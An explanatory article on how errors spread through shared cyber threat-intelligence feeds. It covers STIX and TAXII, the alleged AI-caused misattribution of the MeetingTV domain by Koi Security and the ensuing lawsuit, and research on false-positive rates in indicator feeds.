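# How errors from AI security analysts could spread through shared threat data

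## How does one organisation's finding become another's block?

In threat intelligence sharing, organisations exchange information about cyberattacks so that each can defend itself with what others have learned. Most of what companies and governments exchange consists of indicators, which are technical signs of an attack that software can match against traffic or files, such as a domain name, a network address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Many systems that receive indicators block any connection or file that matches one without anyone examining the entry first, so a wrong entry takes effect as fast as a right one. Some security teams now give part of the work of finding and judging indicators to an AI analyst, a language-model agent that examines security evidence and decides what is malicious, and its mistakes can spread the same way.

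Organisations share threat data because attackers reuse their tools and servers, while each victim sees only its own case. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how security teams produce shared intelligence, starts from the premise that a single victim lacks the wider context it needs for a good defence. By the time the first victim understands the attack, the attacker's domain is of little use to it, but the next target could still block it. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the aim as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase it credits to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

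Organisations usually receive indicators by subscribing to a feed, a regularly updated, machine-readable stream. A blocklist is the list that a firewall, mail filter or name resolver (the service that translates domain names into network addresses) uses to refuse connections. A feed's entries are blocked only if someone connects the feed to a blocklist, and many subscribers use feeds only to search their logs. An allowlist holds known legitimate domains or addresses and exempts them from blocking. A false positive is something legitimate that a source labels malicious. This definition is harder to apply when attackers hijack a legitimate website to distribute malware, because the site is then both legitimate and dangerous.

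One organisation's finding becomes another's block in five steps: observation, verdict, publication, ingestion and enforcement. A hypothetical domain, parcel-invoices.example, can go through all of them.

### Observation and verdict

Suppose an employee of a freight company opens a PDF attached to a plausible email. A script in the file downloads malware, which contacts its command-and-control server, the machine the attackers use to control it, at parcel-invoices.example. In a similar attack that Vasan and colleagues work through, three tools record traces. A sandbox, which is an isolated computer that runs suspicious files to see what they do, identifies the PDF. An intrusion detection system flags the traffic to the server, and monitoring software on the employee's machine logs the malware scanning the internal network. All three tools follow rules that staff or vendors set earlier, and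 normally no person looks at a trace as it is recorded.

A sandbox report can hold thousands of file, registry and network events, with nothing to mark the ones that matter. Alongside parcel-invoices.example, the freight company's logs will show its own server names and the update services and ordinary websites that the machine contacted in the same minutes. In the verdict step, an analyst decides which of these belong to the attacker. Vasan and colleagues point out that a victim's hostname and an attacker's can look exactly alike, so the analyst has to go by context, such as which program contacted the domain, how recently it was registered, and whether anyone else has reported it.

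People still do much of this work, at least in teams that write up their own incidents. Vasan and colleagues asked 18 practitioners at five organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams how they analyse logs to produce intelligence. Respondents could pick several answers: 15 picked scripts that parse the data, 13 manual analysis, five machine learning and three large language models. The sample is tiny, and it is weak evidence about large vendors, which handle suspicious files in bulk. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, a 2024 study of public threat data by Jin, Kim and colleagues, cites an AV-TEST Institute count of more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, which is too many for any staff of analysts to read one at a time.

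### Publication

If the freight company's analyst decides that the domain is hostile, the company can publish it. Someone first has to remove details that identify the victim, such as the employee's email address and the names of internal machines, and put the finding into a format that other organisations' software can read. A person normally reviews this step too, but may be checking for private information rather than whether the domain is hostile. Seventeen of the 18 practitioners named the exposure of private information as a difficulty in sharing, making it the most commonly named problem.

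The common format is STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression, which the standards body OASIS maintains. A STIX indicator is a short piece of structured text. One for the invented domain might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f0c9a52-6d1e-4b7a-9c48-2e5b7d10af63",
  "created": "2026-11-16T14:05:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-16T14:05:00.000Z",
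  "name": "Malware control server",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'parcel-invoices.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-16T09:30:00Z",
  "confidence": 80
}
```

The pattern is the test that the receiving software runs, in this case whether a domain name equals parcel-invoices.example. The `valid_from` field gives the time from which the producer considers the indicator valid, here a few hours before the object was created. The confidence field is a number from 0 to 100 showing how sure the producer is that its own data are correct. Nobody calibrates that number, so two producers can both write 80 and be right at very different rates.

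A lot of this is optional. Under OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), an indicator must have a pattern, a pattern type and a start date. A producer may leave out the confidence, which then counts as unspecified, and may leave out the end date, in which case the indicator never expires. The standard's own sample indicator, for a file belonging to the Poison Ivy malware, has neither. A producer may also omit its identity, as the object above does, and nothing obliges it to attach the observation on which it based the verdict. A fully valid indicator can therefore reach a subscriber as a bare, anonymous assertion that a certain domain is bad. (The format also has a field with which the creator can withdraw an indicator.)

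A companion protocol called TAXII transfers STIX data between organisations. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) specifies how a producer hosts a collection of threat data on a server and how subscribers' software requests it over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol used for ordinary web pages. The standard reserves a name for a second service that would push data to subscribers, but leaves its details to a later version, so subscribers' software has to request the data, typically on a timer. TAXII can carry formats other than STIX, and many feeds use neither standard. Many firewalls can work from a text file with one domain per line.

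### The channels

Who receives the freight company's entry depends on where the company sends it.

Security vendors compile commercial feeds from their own research and their customers' sensors, and sell subscriptions to them. Researchers, volunteers and companies publish open feeds, which are free to anyone. Jin and colleagues collected about six million STIX objects from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023, and found that file signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. STIX allows much richer descriptions of attackers and their methods, but people mostly publish simple entries that a machine can block.

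MISP is open-source software that groups of organisations can use to store indicators and pass them between members' servers. Ten of the 18 practitioners in the survey exchange intelligence through platforms such as MISP. Information sharing and analysis centres let organisations in one industry, such as banking or energy, exchange intelligence under agreed rules. Johnson and colleagues contrast formal communities like these, which may vet their members and bind them by contract, with informal ones, which generally give no assurance that what members post is accurate. Even in a formal community, vetting does not stop an honest, well-run member from posting a wrong domain.

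The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a service that its *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* describes as a real-time exchange of machine-readable indicators between public and private organisations. Participation is free, and CISA's *Cyber Threat Information Sharing (CTIS)* lists companies, federal and local government bodies, sector centres and foreign partners among the participants. The Washington Times (2024) reported an inspector general's finding that the number of indicators shared through AIS fell 93% from 2020 to 2022 because a key federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had still not decided whether or how it would keep using AIS. The law that shields companies from liability when they share threat data has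 been extended only temporarily, until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

Anyone can submit a file, domain or web address to VirusTotal, which shows many security vendors' verdicts on it side by side. Analysts mostly use it to look things up while deciding on a verdict, before they publish anything.

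### Ingestion and enforcement

A hospital might subscribe to a feed that carries the entry for parcel-invoices.example. Its threat intelligence platform, the software that collects indicators from all its feeds, fetches the new object along with everything else published since the last request. This is easy to set up. For example, *CISA AIS* (2026), from the software company Filigran, is a ready-made TAXII configuration that brings the US government's indicators directly into the company's OpenCTI platform.

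In Johnson and colleagues' account of ingestion, the software validates the file, decrypts and unpacks it if necessary, extracts the indicators of interest, ranks them and sorts them by sensitivity. Validation here means checking, through digital signatures and similar methods, that the data arrived intact and came from the stated source, so a wrong verdict with a valid signature passes. Ranking comes closer to judging quality, since it can take into account confidence in the data and the perceived value of the source. But a rule can do the ranking, and Johnson and colleagues encourage subscribers to automate wherever feasible. A person does not normally look at individual entries during ingestion.

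Software cannot use some entries automatically. More than half of the indicator objects that Jin and colleagues examined held their information as narrative text, which someone would have to read and convert. Software can use a domain name in a pattern field or a plain list of addresses without that step.

Enforcement is the step at which a receiving system acts on an indicator by blocking a connection, quarantining a file or isolating a machine. The hospital can load parcel-invoices.example into its name resolver, so that the domain stops working for everyone on its network, or have its monitoring system raise an alert when somebody visits. Johnson and colleagues leave that choice to each recipient, depending on how much it trusts the source and how much disruption it can tolerate. An organisation might use indicators from a trusted source at once, but test or research those from an untrusted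 source first. Some organisations will accept an occasional block on something harmless, while others need their services running so much that they only monitor a suspected attack.

In practice, somebody at the hospital makes this decision once for each feed, usually on the day it subscribes. The setting then applies to every entry the feed ever carries, except those on the hospital's allowlist. If the feed is set to block, a clerk who tries to open parcel-invoices.example gets an error page and may well be the first person at the hospital to notice the entry.

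Subscribers have a decent reason not to review every entry before blocking it, because malicious infrastructure does not last long. Jin and colleagues cite research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, and note that many spam domains live for about a day. In their own data, 72% of web addresses appeared in the STIX sources before VirusTotal had them or on the same day. If an analyst at the hospital reaches the queue the next morning, many of the domains in it may already be dead and the attack they served over. If every subscriber reviewed every entry, the feed would lose much of its value, and the reviews would take up an analyst's time at each organisation.

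### Where an AI analyst fits

A language model can help at nearly every step. At the freight company, it could read the sandbox report and propose which domains belong to the attacker, or write the STIX object. At the hospital, it could rank incoming indicators or extract domains from published incident reports. Researchers have studied this last use for some time. If the model had permission to change firewall rules, it could also apply the blocks.

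The spread of errors depends on whether anyone checks an AI analyst's verdict before it takes effect. An AI analyst is advisory if it gives its verdict to a person who decides whether to publish or block, and autonomous if its verdict is published or acted on without human review. The same model can be advisory in one company and autonomous in another, depending on its permissions and the workflow around it. Human review also varies in thoroughness. An employee who approves 300 proposed indicators in a morning is formally reviewing them but has little time to check each one.

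For now, the evidence from practitioners points to the advisory arrangement. Vasan and colleagues tried three recent models on the tasks involved in producing shared intelligence and concluded that the models can help at each stage, but that an analyst has to review the output every time. Of the 18 practitioners they surveyed, 14 lacked confidence that an AI system would carry out the sharing work correctly.

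Human review at one end of the path does not depend on review at the other. If the freight company's AI analyst is advisory and the hospital blocks automatically, the only person who has looked at parcel-invoices.example works for the freight company. If the AI analyst is autonomous and the hospital only raises alerts, the first person to look is at the hospital, after the entry has already gone out to every other subscriber. If the analyst is autonomous and the hospital blocks automatically, the domain can go from a malware log to a refused connection without anyone having read it.

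The hospital has no reliable way to tell which of these situations it is in. A STIX indicator has no standard field for whether a human reviewed the verdict. OASIS lets a producer name a system or tool as an object's creator, and a producer could add its own label to mark machine verdicts, but both are voluntary, and a subscriber's software may ignore the label.

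## What has happened when wrong indicators spread?

On 30 December 2025 Koi Security, a company that hunts for malicious browser extensions, published a list of indicators for what it described as a Chinese hacking operation. One entry was meetingtv.us, the website of MeetingTV, a US startup that offers online meetings and webinars. Within a week several public DNS resolvers were blocking the site. Koi withdrew the entry in February, but some security products were still flagging the domain in June. MeetingTV is suing, and blames an AI system for the error. There is fairly good evidence that the wrong entry spread fast and was hard to remove, but only weak evidence that an AI system caused it.

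### How the domain got onto the list

Koi Security's *DarkSpectre* attributes three campaigns of malicious extensions (small programs that add functions to a browser) to a single group, which Koi named DarkSpectre. Koi put the total number of affected users at 8.8 million. MeetingTV's trouble comes from the Zoom Stealer, the only one of the three campaigns that Koi had not described before. It consisted of 18 extensions with 2.2 million users. Koi alleged that they collected meeting links, embedded passwords and speakers' details from more than 28 conferencing platforms while working as advertised.

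Koi found the campaign by pivoting, a standard technique in which an analyst moves from one known piece of infrastructure to others that share something with it. The researchers began with two domains from an earlier investigation, infinitynewtab.com and infinitytab.com. They looked for other extensions that contacted those domains, collected more domains from those extensions' code, and searched again. They found more than 100 extensions this way. One of these, which Koi called "Twitter X Video Downloader", contacted infinitynewtab.com and also gathered data from meeting platforms. It sent the data to a function on Google's cloud, and Koi found 17 more extensions using the same function.

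Each step assumes that two extensions that share a domain also share an operator. They often do, but two extensions can also share a domain because of a sponsor's link, an advertising network or borrowed code. The starting domains here were also weak evidence. Koi itself described them as legitimate sites that served new-tab pages and weather widgets, and thought the group had reused them across its extensions.

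In Koi's published evidence, the only particular reason to link the Zoom Stealer to China was the video downloader's contact with infinitynewtab.com. Koi listed several signs of a Chinese operator, including control servers on Alibaba's cloud, registrations in Hubei province, Chinese comments in the code, and fraud aimed at the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. But it offered these for the group as a whole, and the shopping fraud belonged to the other two campaigns. Two of the three domains it listed for the Zoom Stealer were on Google's services.

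The third domain was meetingtv.us. Koi explains what the two Google addresses did and describes a recording service called Zoomcorder as the campaign's "public-facing front", but mentions meetingtv.us only in the list of indicators at the end. That list gives no confidence rating or evidence for individual entries. It also includes infinitynewtab.com and infinitytab.com, which Koi had called legitimate a few pages earlier, in the same form as the control servers. Software that takes in only the list could not tell these sites from the control servers, though a reader of the whole report could.

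Koi withdrew the entry on 12 February 2026. According to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*, Koi wrote that the domain had appeared in code it analysed, but that it had found nothing to tie the domain to the hackers or their servers. So the error came at the verdict step, when somebody or something decided that a domain found in the code belonged to the attacker.

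The domain may well have ended up in the code because it belonged to a sponsor. The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025) names the extensions that Koi listed by ID, and one of them keeps Zoom's "join from web" link visible. That extension's Chrome Web Store page, *Zoom.us Always Show "Join From Web"*, includes the line "Sponsored by MeetingTV.us".

But the same line makes Koi's retraction look too sweeping. MeetingTV had an open commercial tie to at least one of the extensions. When the scanning service urlquery (2025) opened meetingtv.us the day after Koi's report, the page contacted a Google database called zoocorder, which Koi had listed as the place where the Zoom Stealer extensions stored their data. It also contacted a Google function with "webinarstvus" in its name, like the one in Koi's report. None of this shows that the extensions were malicious or that MeetingTV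 did anything wrong, but it suggests that the domain was connected to the listed extensions and that the serious mistake was linking it to a Chinese espionage group.

### How far the entry travelled

Koi published its indicators in a blog post. It wrote the domains with the dot in brackets, as researchers do so that nobody clicks on one by accident. Before a vendor could block the entry, a person or program there had to copy it from the page or receive it from someone who had.

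Two scans by urlquery, which loads a website and records which security services flag it, are the best outside evidence of what followed. On the evening of 31 December, only the public resolver Quad9 flagged meetingtv.us. On 5 January, urlquery (2026) recorded four services flagging it. OpenDNS classified it as phishing, and Quad9, Cloudflare's resolver and DNS4EU classified it as malicious. A resolver that flags a domain this way typically withholds the site's address, so people using that resolver can't load the site.

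The timing fits Koi's report, but two scans cannot show what these services were doing before Koi published. DNS4EU offers a better clue. Between the scans, it began flagging meetingtv.us and the zoocorder database, an obscure address that few people would have had a reason to list. It did not flag the Google function. Koi had written that function's address without its "us-central1-" prefix, so a system that copied Koi's entry exactly would have missed it. This suggests that Koi's list reached DNS4EU, directly or through another feed, and that nobody checked the entries against the live site. I'm inferring this from one scan, but I know of no other explanation that fits as well.

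The scans also contain some evidence in Koi's favour. On 31 December DNS4EU was already flagging an advertising server at webinartv.us, a related site that is not on Koi's list, so at least one service had some other reason to distrust the company's infrastructure.

Apart from the blocking by resolvers, the evidence comes mostly from MeetingTV itself. Asokan (2026), in *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*, reports that MeetingTV names Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare among those that blocked it. According to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*, the lawsuit also describes automatic blocking by corporate firewalls and defence contractors around the world, and a collapse in the company's online visibility and revenue. No independent measurement of the lost traffic has been published with these claims.

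The UAE Cyber Security Council also circulated Koi's findings under its own name. Three days after Koi published them, the council issued *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026), an advisory saying that it "has observed" the campaign and citing only Koi's blog post. The council advised recipients to block the known malicious domains and asked them to pass the advisory on to subsidiaries and partners. The indicators are in an attached file, so the advisory's text does not show whether meetingtv.us was among them. If it was, recipients would have had a government body's assurance that the domain was malicious.

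CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* used Koi's indicators to search for more of the group's infrastructure. An AI tool judged eight of the 15 domains legitimate, and the analysis continued with the other seven. The article does not name the eight. If meetingtv.us was one of them, an automated check had spotted the problem, but people blocking the site could not have learned of it from the article.

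### Who noticed, and how long the repair took

No vendor that blocked the domain is on record as having questioned the entry. MeetingTV's founder, Michael Robertson, noticed the blocks because the company's sites had stopped working for other people. Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report* relays Robertson's account to The Register, in which Koi made no contact before publishing. Robertson asked several security firms why they were blocking the sites, and one answered that its block was based on Koi's report. That reply, known only at second hand, is the only vendor statement that directly ties a block to the listing.

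MeetingTV then asked Koi's leadership to correct the report and to alert the vendors that had labelled its domains malicious. Koi removed the domain 44 days after publishing it. But anyone who copied the list from the blog post in January won't see the edit unless they check the post again. A list on a web page has no equivalent of the STIX field for withdrawing an indicator.

Robertson therefore had to contact vendors one by one. "It's laborious and often impossible because there are hundreds of lists," Robertson told Axios. Most of the vendors either did not reply or indicated that their enterprise customers would expect the blocking to continue. Scans that Axios reviewed showed that by early June some vendors had lowered the domain's rating from malicious to medium risk, while others had not. In early July, Asokan reported, citing Robertson, that some of the company's domains were still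 blocked.

Robertson named Verizon and Palo Alto Networks as two of the companies still blocking the domain. Palo Alto Networks had bought Koi in April. If Robertson is right, one part of the company had withdrawn the finding while another part's products still treated the domain as dangerous. Perhaps nobody had connected the withdrawal with the block, or Palo Alto Networks may have had its own reasons for keeping it.

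Koi argues that vendors had other reasons. In its filings, it cites online complaints about the platform and separate research by the security firm Proofpoint that also labelled MeetingTV malicious. Robertson told Axios that the dispute with Proofpoint was resolved quickly. That would make sense, because Proofpoint could correct its own label, while Koi could not correct other vendors' labels.

The complaints concern WebinarTV, a search engine for recorded webinars that Robertson also runs. The page at meetingtv.us is titled "WebinarTV.us". 404 Media's *WebinarTV Secretly Scraped Zoom Meetings of Anonymous Recovery Programs* reported that the site had recorded support groups whose members expected privacy. Zoom told the outlet that WebinarTV gets into meetings through publicly shared links and records them with a browser extension or "other tools". People made the same complaint in dhzoom's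 thread *Stolen Recording by webinartv.us* on Zoom's user forum, and one pointed to a critical analysis by CyberAlberta, a Canadian provincial government body. Another forum member, who knew people at WebinarTV, doubted in an early reply that they were responsible.

Robertson rejects the criticism, commenting under Schneier on Security's *Company that Secretly Records and Publishes Zoom Meetings* (2026) that the service records only free, public webinars that need no password. Robertson also told 404 Media that the service contacts every host twice and makes removal easy.

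These complaints probably explain little of what happened in the first week of January, because the dated ones are from February to April 2026, after the blocks had begun. They could explain much of what happened later. A vendor that reviewed the domain in April would have found Koi's retraction alongside several accusations of covert recording, and might reasonably have settled on "medium risk". So the five months from listing to early June overstate how long it takes to undo a wrong indicator for a site with no other complaints against it. That objection does not apply to the 44 days Koi took to correct its own page.

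### Whether an AI system made the mistake

In its complaint, MeetingTV calls the false attributions a "direct product" of Koi's "unsupervised reliance" on Wings, Koi's analysis platform (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *MeetingTV challenges Koi's controversial cybercrime claims*). Koi ends its report by promoting Wings as an engine that examines every version of every extension with static analysis, dynamic analysis and "agentic AI". But Koi did not write that Wings had connected meetingtv.us to anything.

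MeetingTV infers the AI's role from the video downloader extension, on which the Chinese connection depended. Asokan and Techzine report MeetingTV's claim that the extension does not exist and that an AI system invented it. Axios describes a narrower argument in the amended complaint, that the extension cannot be found among the IDs Koi listed and that this could indicate an AI error or another basic flaw in the analysis.

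The strong version of the claim may be wrong. The Hacker News matched Koi's IDs to names, and three of the 18 extensions download videos from X: "X (Twitter) Video Downloader" for Chrome, and "Twiter X Video Downloader" and "x-video-downloader" for Firefox. The second differs by one letter from the name in Koi's report, so Koi may have meant that one and corrected the spelling. The narrower complaint still holds, because Koi did not attach an ID to the extension in its account of the discovery, and MeetingTV says Koi never supplied the technical details it asked for. Without those details, an outsider cannot confirm that any of the three contacted infinitynewtab.com.

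No other public evidence points firmly to an AI system. Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's court filings that AI generated the findings, and Palo Alto Networks declined to answer Axios's questions about Koi's use of AI. Koi's account suggests that people did at least some of the work. The researchers say they linked two of the campaigns when they went to flag some domains in their system and got an alert that the domains were already there. However, that passage concerns a different part of the investigation, and a company has reason to make its research read like a detective story.

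An ordinary script could also have made this mistake. A program that extracts every domain from an extension's code and removes the well-known ones would have kept meetingtv.us, and a hurried analyst could have pasted the result into the report. A language model could have done the same, or given a false reason for keeping the domain. The published list would look the same in each case, so only Koi's internal records of what Wings returned for these extensions, who drew up the list, and who approved it could show which happened. MeetingTV has asked the court for early discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, so that nothing disappears.

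A wrong indicator did spread in the MeetingTV case, but it has not been proven that an AI analyst made the error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) lists the AI's role as alleged, and both reports filed under it are news stories about the lawsuit. A count of AI failures based on that database should leave this case out for now or list it separately.

### The arguments in court

MeetingTV sued Koi and its four founders in federal court in Southern California on 18 March 2026, and added Palo Alto Networks as a defendant in May. It wants a retraction and compensatory and punitive damages. Its main allegation is that Koi published findings without enough human checking and presented them as fact. SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations* reports that MeetingTV also alleges Koi published the report during acquisition talks to show off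 its AI platform. Palo Alto Networks paid $400 million for Koi, according to Asokan.

Koi moved to dismiss the case in April. It disputed the cause of the blocks and argued that cybersecurity research is protected speech and that the report never accused MeetingTV of being the hackers. Palo Alto Networks later filed a similar motion, adding that researchers who make good-faith errors on matters of public interest need protection from defamation claims. It called the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging".

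That phrase matters because US law gives advertising less protection than research or opinion. Koi's post can be read as either. Most of it is a long, free technical account that warns users about extensions Koi believed were spying on them, but it ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of the product.

Koi's text does not name MeetingTV, so it is literally true that Koi never accused the company, but that matters less outside court. Koi listed the company's domain under a campaign it attributed to criminals, and the list exists so that others can search for its entries or block them. A firewall that loads the list will block the site whether or not Koi meant to accuse its owner.

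CTech reported on Palo Alto Networks' motion a week after the company filed it, when the court had not yet ruled on whether the case could go forward.

| | Documented | Alleged or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Koi listed a domain it had found in extension code, then withdrew it for lack of evidence | An AI system made the link (MeetingTV) |
| Reach | Four public resolvers flagged the domain by 5 January 2026 | Verizon, Avast and many corporate firewalls blocked it because of Koi's list (MeetingTV) |
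| Who noticed | No vendor on record | The founder, once the sites became unreachable (Robertson) |
| Repair | Koi corrected its report after 44 days; some vendors had still not lowered their rating in early June | Verizon and Palo Alto Networks were still blocking in the summer (Robertson) |

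## How often are shared indicators wrong?

MeetingTV's domain was one wrong entry among the millions of indicators in circulation, and nobody knows what share of the others are wrong. The best recent evidence is one vendor's record of customer complaints. The vendor receives about 20,000 a year, which shows that wrong entries are common in absolute terms, but the error rate can't be calculated from these complaints. Earlier researchers tested feeds directly and ran into the same problem, because there is no complete list of legitimate domains to test them against.

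### Complaints at one large vendor

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, analysed six years of false positive reports from the customers of a large security vendor. They don't name the vendor, but three of the five work at Palo Alto Networks, and they thank the researchers there who built the detectors and reviewed the reports. The vendor's dozens of automatic detectors check about seven billion name lookups a day and flag an average of 1.6 million new domains as malicious. Firewalls at more than 65,000 organisations use these verdicts, so the system is in effect a threat feed that its subscribers have already connected to enforcement.

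A customer who disagrees with a verdict can file a report on a web portal, and one of the vendor's researchers investigates it by hand. The researcher should reject the report if reliable evidence of malice still holds, and accept it if there is no such evidence and something points to a legitimate use. In other cases the researcher has to use judgement. From 2019 to 2024 customers filed 123,491 reports, and the researchers accepted 121,073 of them, or 98%. The accepted reports covered 118,093 different domain names. Once a researcher accepts a report, the vendor's firewalls stop blocking the domain.

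Almost 98% of the reported domain names were reported only once in six years, so the errors were spread across a very large number of obscure sites. In about 19,000 of the accepted reports, the customer said it needed the domain, for example because its phones could no longer reach an internet calling service. Liu and colleagues note that false positives occasionally cost customers money.

For 23,949 of the accepted names, about one in five, the vendor's only source was a third-party feed such as VirusTotal, Spamhaus, URLhaus or Abuse.ch. If one of the vendor's own detectors had also flagged a name, Liu and colleagues credited the detector, so more than 23,949 of the wrongly flagged names may have been on those feeds. These errors got through even though the vendor takes in only the VirusTotal entries that its own algorithm rates as very likely malicious, and drops anything on its allowlists.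 A hospital that loads the same feeds straight into its name resolver has no such filter. Liu and colleagues don't report how many feed entries the vendor took in, so we can't tell from their data whether the feeds were more or less accurate than the vendor's own detectors.

### Why the complaints don't give a rate

Dividing the complaints by the detections almost certainly gives an error rate that is far too low. At 1.6 million detections a day, the vendor would have flagged about 3.5 billion domains in six years, so 118,093 wrong ones would be about one in 30,000.

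Part of the problem is that the 3.5 billion total includes many domain names that nobody has registered. Some malware generates long series of names by formula, so that its operators can register a few when they need a new server. The vendor's detectors flag these names in bulk, although most are unregistered and blocking those harms no one. In March and April 2025 the vendor flagged 15.1 million distinct names under registered domains, or about 250,000 a day. If that pace had held for all six years, there would be roughly one accepted report for every 4,500 such names.

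The rate also differs a lot between detectors. Detectors for malicious websites flagged about 260,000 names a day and drew 86,401 accepted reports in total, roughly one for every 6,600 detections. Detectors that look for general signs of malice, rather than a specific type of attack, drew about one for every 1,300.

Customers also fail to report many errors. Somebody has to try to open the domain, realise that the firewall is at fault, and tell the vendor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a customer may just add the domain to its own allowlist instead of reporting the error. Reports also arrive slowly. About 10% came within a week of the detection, 23% within 30 days, and half within 120 days. Many false positives from late 2024 would therefore have been missing from the data because nobody had reported them yet.

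Liu and colleagues argue that most unreported false positives matter little to users. That is reasonable for the 65,000 organisations with the firewalls, since a block that nobody notices hasn't disrupted anyone's work, but less so for the owners of the blocked sites, who may not be customers. A small shop may lose visitors from thousands of offices without finding out why.

There is some direct evidence of how much customer complaints miss. In the same two months of 2025, Liu and colleagues checked the vendor's detections with a tool that uses a language model to look for web pages showing that a flagged domain has a legitimate owner. The tool found usable search results for only 16,033 of the 15.1 million flagged names, about one in a thousand. Among these unusually well-documented names, the vendor's researchers confirmed 4,338 false positives and corrected the verdicts. Customers normally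 report about 3,400 across the whole list in two months. The 4,338 errors amount to one in 3,500 of all flagged names, and this is a minimum because the tool could not assess names with no web presence.

The 118,093 names also include some domains that were correctly flagged. The researchers accept a report if the domain is clean when they check it, even if it was dangerous when the detector flagged it. Many of the reported websites belonged to small businesses that had been hacked and had removed the malicious code by the time of the complaint. In those cases the original verdict was right, but the block stayed in place after the threat was gone. The count is therefore a minimum for legitimate domains that stayed blocked until someone complained, but not strictly a minimum for wrong verdicts. In the 2025 check, the researchers counted 2,051 hacked sites separately from the 4,338 false positives.

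### The missing answer key

Measuring an error rate requires ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct. A researcher testing software that reads handwritten digits can get ground truth by asking people what the digits are. Nobody has such answers for domains, because people register new ones every day, hackers take over legitimate ones, and an attacker's site may show visitors a blank page. If someone had a complete list of legitimate domains, vendors would use it to avoid blocking those domains by mistake.

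Researchers therefore use stand-ins. *MANTIS* (2025) takes its sample of legitimate domains from lists of popular sites, plus randomly chosen domains that met certain rules. Its reasoning, that attackers' domains seldom stay popular for more than a few days, is sensible, but popular sites are the easy cases. At most 38% of the domains in the complaints Liu and colleagues studied had ever appeared on any of five such lists, so a detector can do very well on popular sites and still make most of its mistakes elsewhere.

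In Liu and colleagues' study, the ground truth is what the vendor's staff thought of the vendor's own verdicts. The staff accepted 98% of reports, so they don't seem to have been defensive. But their evidence isn't wholly independent, because an article by a reputable security company that ties the domain to an attack counts as evidence of malice. Under that guideline, Koi's report could have led staff to turn down a customer who complained about the block on meetingtv.us in January 2026.

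### Obvious errors in the feeds

If nobody can list everything that belongs in a feed, it may still be possible to list some things that certainly don't. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, did this for 47 feeds of network addresses, which they collected every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Some of the feeds were free, some came from paid services, and some from a platform on which companies exchanged threat data with Facebook. If $A$ is the set of addresses in a feed and $A^-$ is the set of addresses that should not be in it, then

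$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{|A \setminus A^-|}{|A|}$$

The right-hand side is the share of the feed left after removing the known errors. A feed of 1,000 addresses with 20 known errors is at most 98% accurate. Its accuracy could be much lower, because the other 980 addresses have passed only this one test.

Li and colleagues put three kinds of address into $A^-$. The first were unroutable addresses, which had not been reachable on the internet at any time in the week before they appeared in the feed, so they could hardly have been used to guess passwords, for example. The second belonged to sites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the study. The third belonged to content delivery networks, companies whose servers each carry pages for many unrelated websites.

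Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one unroutable address, and in 13 these made up more than 1% of the new entries. Twenty-one feeds contained addresses of popular sites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Most feeds had no addresses from content delivery networks, but AlienVault's IP Reputation had 1,040 among its 10,414 new entries, so by this test that feed was at most 90% accurate.

Some of the entries counted as errors may not be mistakes. In one paid spam feed, 79% of the addresses were unroutable, but they were probably included on purpose, since some spam lists cover address ranges that criminals own whether or not they are in use. An address on a content delivery network may have served malware, but Li and colleagues count it as an error because blocking it would also block the innocent sites that share it. That makes sense for a subscriber who blocks listed addresses automatically,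 but someone who only searches old logs for signs of an attack might want the entry.

File hashes were wrong less often. Li and colleagues compared eight hash feeds with registries of known software, and under 1% of the hashes in each feed matched. But the matches included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator, perhaps because malware had injected itself into those programs and users blamed the wrong file.

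For internet scanning, Li and colleagues had something closer to ground truth. The University of California, San Diego monitors a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, which receives very little legitimate traffic. Anyone scanning the whole internet for weak points will eventually reach it. Over three months, 85% of the addresses in the scanning feeds appeared there. The other 15% may have been errors, or scanners that chose their targets more carefully. The feeds were therefore mostly accurate, but together they listed fewer than 2% of the 20.7 million scanning addresses that the monitors detected.

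### Checking one source against another

Subscribers without ground truth can rarely corroborate an entry by checking a second source, because the second source usually doesn't list it. In most of the categories that Li and colleagues studied, over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed.

Paid feeds also overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid services, which one of the researchers could access as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. Services of this kind cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The comparison covered the indicators that each vendor published from 2013 to 2018 for the same 22 attacker groups. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. Even for the group with the most agreement, only 21% of network addresses appeared in both. Indicators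 that did appear in both reached the second feed more than a month after the first, on average. Under 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of four open feeds.

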